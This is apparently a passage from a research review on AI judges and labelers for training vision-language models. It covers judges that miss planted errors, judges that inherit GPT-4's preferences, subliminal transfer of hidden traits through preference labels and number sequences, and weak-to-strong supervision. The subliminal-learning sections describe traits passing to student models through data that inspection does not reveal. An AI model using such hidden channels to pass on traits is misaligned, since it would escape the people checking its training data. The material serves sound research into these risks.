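| Labeler | Correct labels (%) | Signal on text pairs | Signal on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| flips 20% of all labels at random | 80 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
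| guesses on text | 95 | 0 | 1 |
| always wrong on text | 90 | −1 | 1 |

The student learns to read text only from the least accurate labeler. Training on the labeler with 90% correct labels makes it misread text, and collecting more pairs makes this worse. The effect is less clear-cut in real students, because all pairs train the same weights and good labels on other subjects may help a little with text.

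An overall agreement rate can't distinguish these labelers. If text pairs made up a tenth of the data, a check of 200 pairs, like the one for VLFeedback, would include about 20 of them. A labeler could get all 20 wrong and still agree with people on 90% of the pairs. To find such a weakness, researchers need to plant known errors and count how many of each kind the labeler misses.

### What current judges miss

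Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind in *Seeing Isn't Believing* and gave it to four recent models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B, the only open one. They took 600 questions about images from seven benchmarks and had Gemini write a good answer to each. Gemini then copied the answers and planted errors of 18 kinds in the copies. For example, it changed strawberries to raspberries in one copy, and in another it added a bright red shopping bag to the description of a pedestrian in the rain.

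Human reviewers removed errors that were too obvious and separated out changes that shouldn't affect a score, such as paraphrases. This left 1,253 harmful changes and 473 harmless ones. A second, larger part of the benchmark tests judges on generated images.

Khan and colleagues counted a failure when a judge scoring answers one at a time gave the damaged copy the same score as the original. When a judge compared the two directly, they counted a failure unless it chose the original alone. They ran each comparison in both orders. The table gives failure rates for text answers, in percent.

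| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 (range) | Qwen3.5-397B (open) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one overall score | 32.3 | 41.6–44.1 | 40.6 |
| scores on separate criteria | 27.8 | 24.6–28.2 | 33.3 |
| score, with the original answer as a reference | 15.1 | 18.7–19.9 | 21.8 |
| direct comparison | 13.1 | 15.7–22.8 | 14.3 |
| direct comparison on separate criteria | 11.6 | 14.5–15.7 | 13.7 |

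The failure rates above 50% mentioned in the abstract occurred only when the judges scored generated images one at a time. The highest rate for text answers was 47.6%, from a judge that used a general rubric.

When scoring single answers, the judges had most trouble with visual errors (such as swapped objects, wrong colors or positions, and invented details) and contextual errors (such as calling a kimono a sari). They failed far less often on both when they compared answers directly. In generated images, they had most trouble with physical impossibilities, such as shadows that point toward the light.

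The failures on visible things matter most for labels meant to reduce hallucination. But 131 of the 500 changes in that group made an answer vaguer or left something out, for instance by turning an "orange tabby cat" into a "feline". RLAIF-V's scoring rule would miss these changes even if its labeler made no visual errors.

Openness made no consistent difference. On text answers, Qwen3.5 was second only to Gemini in all four versions of direct comparison that the team tried, but it was the worst of the four models at scoring on separate criteria. Qwen3.5 is only one open model, and it has 397 billion parameters, so its results are weak evidence of how a 12B or 34B labeler would perform. Gemini may also have had an advantage because it wrote both the good answers and the errors.

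### Why comparison did better than scoring

The two answers in each pair were nearly identical, so a judge that saw both could find the difference and check it against the image, while a judge that saw only one had to check every statement in it. Seeing both answers helps less with natural pairs, as Li and colleagues' scorers showed when they had to choose among 16 different captions.

Part of the advantage comes from how Khan and colleagues counted failures. A judge that misses an error and scores both answers the same fails every time, but one that misses it in a comparison and guesses still picks the original about half the time. So a 14% failure rate in comparisons could mean that the judge missed about 28% of the errors, which is close to the rates for scoring on separate criteria. The exact figure depends on how the two orders are combined.

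The harmless changes suggest that the judges did guess. The right verdict on these pairs was a tie, which the judges gave only 12% to 23% of the time. With the plain prompt, Gemini's score changed for 68% of the damaged answers but also for 57% of the harmless rewordings, so a changed score is weak evidence that Gemini had detected an error. Some of the harmless changes may have been debatable, but probably not most of them.

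A judge's reluctance to call ties is itself a problem for preference training, because every tie it breaks becomes a preference pair in which neither answer is more accurate. These pairs only add noise if the judge breaks ties at random, but if it breaks them by style, they teach the student that style.

More computation didn't reliably help, and in direct comparison with criteria and rules, the judges generally did worse at higher reasoning settings. They also sometimes described an error in their explanation without lowering the score, as GPT-4V did with the color error in the barn photo. Detection improved slightly when errors mentioned only in the explanations were also counted.

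### A possible blind spot for text

Yu and colleagues report RefoMB results for each skill, which can be used to look for a blind spot in a model that labeled its own answers. The table gives trustworthiness win rates against GPT-4V on the 261 questions in the test split, before and after OmniLMM trained on its own labels. The last column converts the change into a number of questions, counting a tie as half a win.

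| Skill | Questions | OmniLMM (%) | RLAIF-V 12B (%) | Wins gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine-grained perception | 61 | 54.1 | 65.6 | 7 |
| reading text | 28 | 33.9 | 32.1 | −0.5 |
| all eight skills | 261 | 45.4 | 54.8 | 24.5 |

This pattern would appear if OmniLMM couldn't read the text in images, because it then couldn't tell a right reading from a wrong one, and its labels couldn't improve the student's reading. The student's lack of practice is a less likely cause, since the training questions included some from TextVQA, a dataset about text in photographs.

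But the evidence is weak. If text reading had improved by the average of 9.4 points, the model would have won fewer than three more of the 28 questions, and a shortfall that small could easily be chance.

Even a real shortfall wouldn't prove the labels caused it. If the student never reads a sign correctly in any of its sampled answers, even a perfect labeler has no correct answer to prefer. RLAIF-V 7B also did poorly at reading text, although a much stronger model had labeled its data, but that result comes from only 11 questions.

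A direct test would give OmniLMM true and false claims about text in images and measure how often it accepts each. The labels would be the likely cause if it accepted both equally often, but not if it rejected most of the false ones. Yu and colleagues report no such measurement.

### Judges that inherit GPT-4's preferences

There is better evidence that a labeler's preferences can reach a model trained on its verdicts. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025; a different Liu from the one behind OViP) studied judges of text. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral 7B, an open language model, on GPT-4's verdicts and explanations, and another on GPT-3.5's for the same pairs of answers. Some of the pairs included answers by GPT-4.

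They then tested both judges on pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the worse answer, under instructions to go off topic, make factual errors or leave the answer incomplete. Another model wrote the better answer. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent on these pairs and on two tests based on ordinary human preferences.

| Judge | Bad GPT-4 answer against a better one | MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
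| Mistral 7B, untrained | 32.2 | 57.1 | 46.2 |
| trained on GPT-3.5's verdicts | 26.9 | 69.5 | 56.5 |
| trained on GPT-4's verdicts | 18.2 | 70.0 | 58.3 |

The judge trained on GPT-4's verdicts did better than the other judge on the two ordinary tests, but much worse when GPT-4 had written the bad answer. Training on a second set of pairs gave the same ordering, with 25.3% for the GPT-4-trained judge and 31.4% for the other.

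To test whether the explanations contributed to the bias, Liu and colleagues kept only the training pairs on which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict. The judge trained on GPT-4's explanations still did worse, at 18.0% against 23.0%. Agreement on verdicts therefore doesn't remove the bias if the judge also learns from one model's explanations.

The result doesn't show that the judge recognizes GPT-4 as the writer, because a judge with a general preference for polished writing could score the same on this test. Even the untrained Mistral model did worse than chance. In the examples the team examined, the judge valued vivid writing and depth of knowledge and overlooked that the answer was off topic. A student can learn to write off-topic answers whether the judge prefers GPT-4's writing or polished writing in general.

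LLaVA-Critic, which learned mostly from GPT models, seems susceptible to the same problem. When it labels a pair of answers from a student, neither comes from a GPT model, so this kind of bias could only favor answers that resemble GPT's. Liu and colleagues didn't train a student on the judge's labels.

### Traits that pass through labels alone

Readers can see style in the preferred answers. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels can also carry a preference that readers wouldn't recognize in the answers. The student and judge were both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B, a text-only model.

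The student received prompts such as "continue the sequence 796, 689, 494" and wrote five continuations for each. The judge's instructions said that it loved cats. For each continuation $c$, the team computed how much these instructions raised its probability:

$$\Delta s(c)=\log p_{\text{cat}}(c)-\log p_{\text{neutral}}(c).$$

The highest-scoring continuation became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer. Magistrali and colleagues trained a student with DPO on up to 30,000 of these pairs. They trained a second student on the same pairs with the labels swapped, and a control student on pairs chosen by a judge without the cat instructions. They then asked each student 50 differently worded questions about which of five animals was its favorite. They repeated the experiment with lions and pandas.

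| Animal | Shift from control, labels as given | Shift from control, labels swapped | Questions on which the first student liked the animal more than the second (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 82 |
| lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 96 |
| panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 52 |

For cats and lions, number sequences pushed the student toward the judge's favorite animal, and swapping the labels pushed the student away from it. There was almost no effect for pandas. The paper describes the channel as one bit per pair, but the judge also chooses which two of the five continuations to use. There are 20 possible ordered pairs, so its choice carries up to 4.3 bits per prompt.

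According to the abstract, the effect strengthens over repeated rounds. This held for ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred sequences, where the effects were small. But with DPO, the gap between the two students shrank in the second round, from 13.3 to 8.2 for cats and from 13.2 to 9.6 for lions.

The effect also depended on access to the judge's probabilities. When the judge only had to name the better of two continuations, the results became weak and inconsistent. When only instructions biased the judge, the student trained on its choices didn't like cats more than the swapped student did on any of the 50 questions. When the team also fine-tuned the judge to have the preference, it passed on a liking for lions but not for cats.

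This limits what the experiment implies for VLM labelers. Neither GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback nor the claim-by-claim verdicts in RLAIF-V measure how probable the student's wording is under a biased model. RLAIF-V's best-of-N reward comes closer because it compares an answer's probability under two models, but Yu and colleagues used it only to choose among finished answers. A team that used it to choose training pairs would have more reason to worry about hidden traits.

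### A visual preference carried by numbers

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, found a related effect in models that take images. They fine-tuned a teacher VLM on 2,000 pairs of animal photos so that it always chose, for example, the panda. They trained a control teacher on the same photos to choose the panda only half the time.

Both teachers then did an unrelated task in which they counted the colored shapes in a picture and wrote eight numbers from a range that depended on the count. For four shapes, the range was 25 to 49. In one case, the biased teacher wrote 34 38 40 42 44 47 49 32 and the control teacher wrote 34 48 25 42 27 33 45 32, both of which are correct.

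The team kept 8,000 pictures for which both teachers had given the correct count and trained one student on each teacher's counts. Both students started from the weights the teachers had before fine-tuning. The students then chose one image from each of 1,200 panels with six animals.

The largest effect was for pandas in Qwen2.5-VL 3B. The biased teacher's student chose the panda 40.4% of the time and the control student 30.5%, a difference of 9.9 points (95% interval 7.8 to 12.1). The teachers in that case always wrote their most probable numbers. When they sampled their numbers at random instead, the difference fell to 1.6 points.

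The result for lions was steadier in the same model, with differences of 5.7 and 5.3 points for the two ways of writing numbers. In the 7B model, dolphins showed the largest effect, at 6.0 points with sampling and 3.3 without. Five preferences about faces, such as a liking for headwear, moved by 1.3 to 3.5 points in a 2B model, and some intervals included zero.

These are small fractions of the teachers' own preferences. In the lion experiment with sampled numbers, the biased teacher chose the lion 88 percentage points more often than the control teacher, so about 6% of the preference reached the student. The panda result is also the largest of the results from 48 combinations of model, animal and way of writing numbers. The intervals come from resampling the test panels, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the team repeated the training.

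In the panda case, the effect grew with more data, from 3.2 points with 512 pictures to 9.9 with 8,000. However, the larger sets also meant more training steps, and the effect did not grow for some other models and animals.

The student's wording changed as well. Hatami and colleagues removed the animal names from the explanations and compared them on the 334 panels where both students and the biased teacher chose the same image. On a 0-to-100 measure of words shared with the biased teacher, that teacher's student scored 14.5 and the control student scored 8.8.

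The students could still identify the animals almost perfectly when asked, so the numbers changed their choices but not their recognition. The experiment doesn't show that a false belief about an image, or a habit of hallucinating, can pass to a student this way. The students also learned by imitating the teacher's numbers, which carry far more information than a choice between two answers. Hatami's team worked with images but not preference labels, and Magistrali's team did the reverse, so neither paper tests whether a hidden trait can pass through a VLM's preference labels.

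### What a shared starting point means for self-labeling

Hatami and colleagues explain the effect by the shared starting weights. Call these weights $\theta_0$. Fine-tuning moves the teacher to $\theta_0+\varepsilon u$, where $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $\varepsilon$ is the distance (no longer an error rate). If training on the teacher's numbers moves the student by $\delta$, the student's squared distance from the teacher changes by

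$$\|\delta\|^2-2\varepsilon\,\delta^\top u.$$

Suppose the models have only two weights, the teacher has moved by (1, 0), and training on the numbers moves the student by (0.1, 0.3). The squared distance between them changes by 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, so the student is closer to its teacher even though it moved mostly in another direction. A small step in the teacher's direction can therefore give the student a little of every behavior that the teacher gained from fine-tuning, including the liking for pandas.

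This argument assumes that the teacher and student start from the same weights, because the same step would generally have a different effect in a model with different weights. Both papers cite earlier work on language models in which hidden traits passed more strongly between models with the same base or architecture. Hatami and colleagues started every student from its teacher's base, so their experiments don't measure how much weaker the effect would be with a different base.

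When OmniLMM labels its own answers, it has no additional trait to pass on, because the labeler is exactly the student's starting point and $\varepsilon$ is 0. The risk is that it shares the student's weaknesses and so may miss the student's errors. LLaVA 1.5, for example, confirmed about three fifths of its own false object mentions.

Hidden transfer is more likely when a fine-tuned judge labels answers from its own base model. LLaVA-Critic does this, because both the judge and its main students began as LLaVA-OneVision. If fine-tuning on GPT-4o's judgements gave the judge unwanted traits, students that share its starting weights would pick them up most easily. The benchmarks that Xiong's team used wouldn't reveal this. However, LLaVA-Critic gives its verdicts in words, and such verdicts carried hidden traits poorly in the text experiments.

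An outside judge such as GPT-4V is probably less likely to pass on hidden traits, since it doesn't share the student's starting weights. It can still pass on a visible style and its own blind spots. But these blind spots differ from the student's, so it can correct errors that the student can't detect. For a developer choosing a labeler today, I expect shared blind spots to matter more than hidden traits, which have so far appeared only when researchers planted them.

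### Which remedies help with which errors

Presenting each pair in both orders is a simple remedy for position bias, but it doesn't correct errors that the judge can't detect. Khan and colleagues' judges still failed on 12% to 23% of the text answers.

Adding a second labeler helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two labelers each miss 30% of false claims. If their misses are independent, both miss 9% of them. If their misses overlap, that figure can reach 30%, and their agreement makes a wrong label look reliable. Models trained on similar data probably fall somewhere in between.

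Liu and colleagues tested whether a second labeler, GPT-3.5, could counter GPT-4's influence. GPT-3.5 judged the same pairs, and the team trained a small reward model on the pairs where the two labelers agreed. They dropped training pairs if this model's scores for the two answers were too close. GPT-3.5 then listed the serious flaws in both answers and rewrote GPT-4's explanations to account for them.

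Accuracy on the bad GPT-4 answers rose from 18.2% to 39.1%, and accuracy on most of the ordinary tests also improved. Simply mixing the two models' data gave only 19.4%. The full method still did worse than chance, and it depended heavily on the cutoff for dropping pairs. Accuracy was 27.7% with a lower cutoff and 23.9% with a higher one. With the best cutoff, filtering the verdicts alone gave 27.4% and rewriting the explanations alone gave 33.5%, so more of the bias seems to have come from the explanations.

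Claim-by-claim questions mainly reduce the influence of preferences unrelated to accuracy. RLAIF-V's labeler isn't shown an answer's length, tone or layout, which may be part of why its labels were so much better than those from whole-answer scoring. The questions also direct the labeler to one detail at a time, which should help it notice errors it can see. They don't help with details it can't make out, such as the text on a sign it can't read.

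Correcting a true blind spot in the labeler requires outside information, such as the human-made object labels and answer keys that Li and colleagues used to retrain their scorer. Testing the labeler before relying on it takes less human work. If the labeler missed 30 of 100 planted errors of one kind, such as misread signs, the margin of error on its miss rate would be about nine percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a serious weakness, and the developer could then send pairs of that kind to people or to another model.

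Inspecting the training data may not reveal hidden traits, so the finished student needs to be tested. Hatami and colleagues checked that all 8,000 examples had the right count, the right format and no animal names. The student's preference for pandas appeared only when they showed it pictures of animals and compared its choices with those of a control student.

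## Weak-to-strong experiments: students more capable than their labelers

Most of the labelers in the experiments so far were at least as capable as their students. Developers of the strongest models have no such labeler, and people may be unable to check some of those models' output. In weak-to-strong supervision, a more capable model learns from labels provided by a less capable one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) introduced this experiment as a stand-in for people supervising a model smarter than themselves.

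### The labeler, the student and the ceiling

The design uses three training runs on the same task. First, the team trains a small model on true labels and measures its accuracy. The small model then labels new examples, and a large model, the student, trains on those labels. A second copy of the large model trains on the true labels, and its accuracy is the ceiling, the level the large model can reach with correct labels.

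The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from labeler to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{labeler}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{labeler}}.$$

If the labeler scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the PGR is 10/20 = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student scores the same as its labeler, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones. If the student scores below its labeler, the PGR is negative.

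A student's 70% would be hard to interpret without the ceiling. The PGR would be 0.91 if the student scored 71% when trained on true labels, but only 0.29 if it scored 95%.

### Language tasks and reward modeling

Burns's team used language models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to pretrain as the smallest. On 22 datasets of yes-or-no questions about topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, the students nearly always beat their labelers. When a model at the level of GPT-2 labeled data for GPT-4, the student typically recovered about half the gap.

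The results were much worse for reward modeling, where the models had to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. Of the tasks tested, this is the closest to preference labeling for VLMs. The students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the labeler was not much smaller than the student. Burns and colleagues leave open why the results differed. They didn't train an assistant on the resulting reward models, so the experiment doesn't show how the remaining errors would affect written answers.

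For reward modeling, the team first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, ignoring which answers people had preferred, and then trained it on the weak labels. This raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Stopping the training at the best moment brought it to 30–40%, but finding that moment required true labels.

### Drawing out knowledge or copying errors

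Burns and colleagues argue that a student can surpass its labeler because it already has most of the relevant knowledge from pretraining. A model that can write complicated code probably also represents internally whether the code does what the user asked. The weak labels only have to indicate which part of its knowledge the task calls for.

One experiment supports this explanation. A linear classifier, trained with true labels on the internal features of large language models, averaged 72% accuracy on the original models and 78% on models that had first been trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on true labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the models' features.

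The student risks learning to predict its labeler's labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data, this is what the training rewards, and the PGR would fall to 0. The students did copy some errors, since their rate of agreement with their labelers was often higher than the labelers' accuracy. If a labeler is right 60% of the time and the student agrees with it 75% of the time, the student must be repeating a wrong answer in at least 15% of cases. In reward modeling with a large gap between the two models, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data.

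To discourage copying, the team mixed the student's own opinion into the label. Let $f_w$ be the labeler's probability that the answer is yes, and let $\hat f$ be the student's own verdict, rounded to 0 or 1. The student then trains towards

$$(1-\alpha)f_w+\alpha\hat f.$$

If the labeler gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student leans towards "yes", and $\alpha$ is 0.5, then the target is 0.65 and the student keeps its answer. With the smallest labeler and the largest student, this confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it can reinforce the student's mistakes, and it did slightly worse than plain training for the smaller students.

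Larger students copied fewer of their labelers' errors than smaller students did. This is encouraging but may not carry over to human supervision. The students had no particular training in predicting small language models, whereas future models will have learned from a great deal of human writing and may predict human errors easily.

### Reward models on unfamiliar data

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) returned to reward modeling with open language models. Llama 1B labeled data for Llama 8B, and Qwen3 1.7B labeled data for Qwen3 8B. The experiments used three datasets of preferences about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. For each dataset, the small model trained on one half with true labels and then labeled the other half for the student.

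The table shows the results of plain training on the weak labels when the test and training data came from the same dataset. Gains are in percentage points of accuracy over the labeler.

| Dataset | Llama, gain | Llama, PGR (%) | Qwen, gain | Qwen, PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.71 | 32 | −3.06 | −88 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.13 | 99 | 0.45 | 173 |
| UltraFeedback | 1.74 | 73 | −0.41 | −89 |
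| Anthropic Harmless | 3.09 | 123 | 1.48 | 161 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.91 | 146 | 0.82 | about 1,000 |
| RAIL | 1.03 | 56 | −0.51 | −19 |

The extreme PGR values come from dividing by very small gaps. A PGR of about 1,000% from a gain of 0.82 points implies that the ceiling was less than a tenth of a point above the labeler. The Llama gaps were larger, roughly 2 to 5 points, and the students recovered at least a third of the gap. Labelers this close to the ceiling are hardly weak, which limits the comparison with the OpenAI experiments, where the PGR was 10%. Half of the Qwen students still scored below their labelers.

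Le's team also tested each student on the other two datasets about the same quality. The students beat their labelers in 22 of these 24 tests, tied in one and lost the other by 0.04 points. The failure that the paper emphasizes is the students' gap to the ceiling, which averaged 1.0 point on familiar data and 6.4 points on unfamiliar data. Le and colleagues attribute only 1.15 of the 6.4 points to the weak labels. The larger problem is that preferences learned from one dataset don't carry over well to another, since strong models trained on true labels also transferred badly.

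Their remedy, ANCHOR, penalizes a student whose internal features move too far from those of the pretrained model. It reduced the average shortfall on unfamiliar data to 5.5 points and the part due to weak labels to 0.23. The confidence loss was less dependable, improving the result on familiar data over plain training in six of the 12 runs and worsening it in the other six.

### How much the student must already know

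If weak labels draw out existing knowledge, they should fail when the student has little of it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with 154 copies of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different stages of pretraining. They froze each copy and trained a linear layer on top to predict preferences about helpfulness or harmlessness. The labels came from a model of about 1 billion parameters in the same family.

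The earliest copies, roughly the first 15 with Pythia and the helpfulness data, did worse than their labeler. Later copies passed the labeler, and then accuracy leveled off and fluctuated. Copies did better as students when a linear classifier could read the relevant concept more accurately from their features.

Yao and colleagues also derive the plateau in a simplified mathematical model. If the student starts close enough to the right weights $v_*$, its expected squared distance from them after $T$ steps is at most

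$$q^T D_0+(1-q^T)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right),$$

apart from a term that vanishes as the number of weights grows. Here $D_0$ bounds the distance at the start, and $q$ is slightly below 1, so the first term shrinks as training goes on. The other quantities are the step size $\delta$, the noise in the gradients $G$, the curvature of the loss $\mu$ and the labeler's systematic bias $\phi$. Smaller steps reduce the noise term but leave the bias term alone, and doubling the bias quadruples it. This is the same reason that more pairs can't correct a labeler's systematic errors.

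The early copy of Pythia in this experiment has 6.9 billion parameters but has learned very little, so it is hardly the more capable model. In the simplified model, a student without pretraining fails even on true labels. The results confirm that size doesn't replace knowledge, but they don't show how much more a student must know to make up for a poor labeler.

### When to ignore the labeler

A student that can already answer a question correctly gains nothing from a weaker model's wrong label. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, therefore trained Qwen 14B, an open language model, to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, shifted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

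In one example, the student must classify "acid snow" as a correct or incorrect answer to the question of what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain. It estimated only a 13% chance that its judgment was right, so it would defer to the labeler.

The table shows accuracy in percent for two labelers, GPT-2 and Qwen 1.8B. SciQ contains science questions, and BoolQ and CosmosQA contain questions about a passage of text.

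| Labeler and dataset | Labeler | Student, plain | Student, selective | Ceiling | PGR, plain (%) | PGR, selective (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 83.3 | 93.4 | 46 | 65 |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 68.6 | 89.9 | 4 | 15 |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 89.7 | 21 | 35 |
| Qwen 1.8B, SciQ | 83.8 | 88.1 | 90.6 | 93.4 | 45 | 71 |
| Qwen 1.8B, BoolQ | 78.9 | 80.9 | 83.4 | 89.9 | 18 | 41 |
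| Qwen 1.8B, CosmosQA | 79.1 | 81.4 | 83.9 | 89.7 | 21 | 45 |

Selective training did better in every row, but most of the gap remained in four of the six. The worst case was BoolQ, where the student could have reached 89.9% with true labels but barely surpassed GPT-2 when trained on GPT-2's labels. The confidence loss lowered the student's accuracy there to 62.2%, below its labeler's.

This method, too, needs true labels, because the student learns when it is right from questions with known answers. Lang and colleagues took these questions from other datasets. They report that the skill carries over to other tasks and difficulty levels. It is harder to test whether it would carry over to problems that people can't solve.

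### Weak labels for image classifiers

Burns's team included a small experiment with images. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labeled photographs for two DINO models, which had learned from unlabeled images. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time. The larger student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 42%. The smaller one reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 58%.

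Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, tested many more pairs of image classifiers. Their headline results combine the labeler's predictions with true labels, so they don't show what weak labels can do alone. The runs without true labels are more relevant, and their figures allow a rough PGR:

| Labeler and student | Labeler (%) | Student (%) | Student on true labels (%) | PGR (%) |
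|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet-V1 and ResNet32×4, CIFAR-100 | 72.4 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 74 |
| MobileNet-V2 and ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 66.9 | 73.3 | 80.4 | 48 |
| ResNet50 and ViT-B, ImageNet | 80.4 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 62 |

A version of the confidence loss that adjusts the weight $\alpha$ for each image added another 6 to 10 points of PGR. The figures may be inflated, though. Guo's team adapted ordinary distillation, in which the labeler usually labels the images it was trained on. If it did so here, its labels were more accurate than its test score suggests, and the supervision was stronger than it appears. Burns's team avoided this problem by having the labeler label examples it had not trained on.

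Jinhao Li, Erfani and colleagues (2025) also kept the two sets of images apart in *Exploring Weak-to-Strong Generalization for CLIP-based Classification*. Their student was CLIP, which matches images with text, and the labelers were ordinary image classifiers. The task was to sort pictures in six styles into 345 categories.

The team trained the student in several ways. The simplest appears to use only the labeler's best guess for each image, and another uses the labeler's probabilities for all the categories. The team's own method starts with a vector for each category, CLIP's encoding of "a photo of a" plus the category name, and adjusts these vectors by training on the labeler's probabilities. All figures are accuracy in percent.

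| Pictures | Labeler | Student, best guesses | Student, probabilities | Student, category vectors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clip art | 67.2 | 67.0 | 70.7 | 73.1 | 74.3 |
| infographics | 31.7 | 30.6 | 35.8 | 46.1 | 50.8 |
| paintings | 67.9 | 64.9 | 68.3 | 71.8 | 72.2 |
| quick drawings | 46.7 | 45.6 | 48.2 | 48.0 | 49.9 |
| photographs | 85.1 | 82.7 | 83.7 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| sketches | 52.3 | 55.3 | 59.9 | 64.0 | 66.6 |

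With the simplest training, the more capable student still did worse than its labeler on five of the six styles. Training on the labeler's probabilities put the student ahead on every style except photographs, so the form of the labels also matters.

PGR for category vectors was high, at 75% for infographics and 82% for sketches. But when Li and colleagues tried five labelers on the clip art, with accuracies from 51.3% to 69.5%, the students' accuracy ranged only from 71.8% to 72.5%. Most of that accuracy probably came from pretraining. The main results don't include CLIP's accuracy before it was trained on the weak labels, so we can't tell from them how much the labels added.

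Image classification is an easier test than judging open-ended answers. The labeler chooses from a fixed list and each image has one accepted category, so everyone can agree on the true labels and the ceiling. A VLM's answer may contain 20 claims, some true and some false, and people often disagree about which of two answers is better, as VLFeedback's volunteers did. A student trained on human preferences would learn from labels many people would dispute, so even the ceiling would be uncertain. The OpenAI results suggest that this difference affects how much students recover, since they recovered about half of the gap on questions with fixed answers and a tenth of it on preferences.

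### What the VLM labeling experiments lack

Neither RLAIF-V nor Silkie tests supervision by a weaker model. In RLAIF-V, the 7B student learned from a larger labeler, and the 12B model labeled its own answers. Silkie learned from a far stronger labeler.

The RLAIF-V experiments also have no ceiling, so we can't compute a PGR for them. To get a ceiling, Yu and colleagues would have needed to have people check the same claims in the same answers, then train another copy of the student on those labels. Their runs with human corrections can't be used as the ceiling because the corrections changed the answers as well as the labels.

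There seems to be no published experiment in which a clearly weaker VLM labels written answers for a stronger one. *Transferable Model-agnostic Vision-Language Model Adaptation for Efficient Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) calls using weaker VLMs to adapt stronger ones an emerging research challenge, but it covers visual recognition with models like CLIP.

The closest result comes from Yueying Li's team. Their scorer, built on Qwen3-VL 2B, beat the 8B model's most common answer on hard questions about photographs. The 8B model didn't train on the scorer's choices, so the experiment doesn't show whether that model would have learned from them.

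A proper experiment with VLMs would also need to measure the large VLM's hallucination rate before preference training, which the original design does not include, because a VLM can already write answers at that point. Suppose that a small VLM trained on verified labels hallucinates in 40% of its answers, a large VLM trained on the small one's labels in 20%, and a copy of the large VLM trained on verified labels in 10%. The PGR is (40 − 20)/(40 − 10) = 0.67. But if the large VLM's rate was already 20% before any of this training, the weak labels did not reduce it.

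### Claim-by-claim scoring with a weaker labeler

The best reason to think a weaker VLM could supervise a stronger one is that checking a claim can be easier than writing a good answer. Burns and colleagues note that other methods of supervising strong models often rely on this difference, or on splitting a problem into simpler parts. RLAIF-V's scoring relies on both, and it helped even when LLaVA 1.5 7B was the labeler.

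One objection is that objects in photographs are unusually easy to check. A short claim can still be hard to judge. For example, splitting an X-ray report into sentences doesn't make it any easier to judge the claim "The shadow on this X-ray is harmless."

A stronger student may also know things that its labeler can't confirm. If the student correctly identifies a bird as a female linnet and the labeler can't tell a linnet from a sparrow, the labeler may well reject the claim. Under RLAIF-V's rule, "a small brown bird" would then score higher. Enough such pairs would teach the student to be vague about the things it knows better than its labeler.

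Reasoning raises a further problem, because two solutions may have few steps in common. The labeler in the earlier self-labeling example, which rejects 40% of false claims and 5% of true ones, gets about 93% of its labels right when two answers differ in a single claim. Two descriptions of the same photo are often close to this case, because they share most of their claims and the verdicts on shared claims cancel out. But if two solutions to a mathematics problem each have 20 steps that the other lacks, and one of those steps is wrong, the correct solution wins 46% of the time, the flawed one wins 27%, and the rest are ties. Excluding ties, only 63% of the labels are correct, although the labeler judges each step as accurately as before.

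Some steps can't be judged on their own. For example, whether a chess move is the best one depends on the replies to it. OpenAI's results for chess puzzles were mixed, and the PGR was close to zero with the smallest labelers. In a separate experiment, OpenAI trained models only on easy puzzles with correct solutions. The models got better at easy puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

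The objection doesn't apply to all reasoning about images. To say which of two bars in a chart is taller and by how much, a model has to read two values and subtract, and a weaker model could check each step. Claim-by-claim scoring by a weaker VLM therefore seems most likely to work for visible details and short calculations based on them. For long arguments and expert judgements, the labeler would probably need help from tools, reference answers or people.
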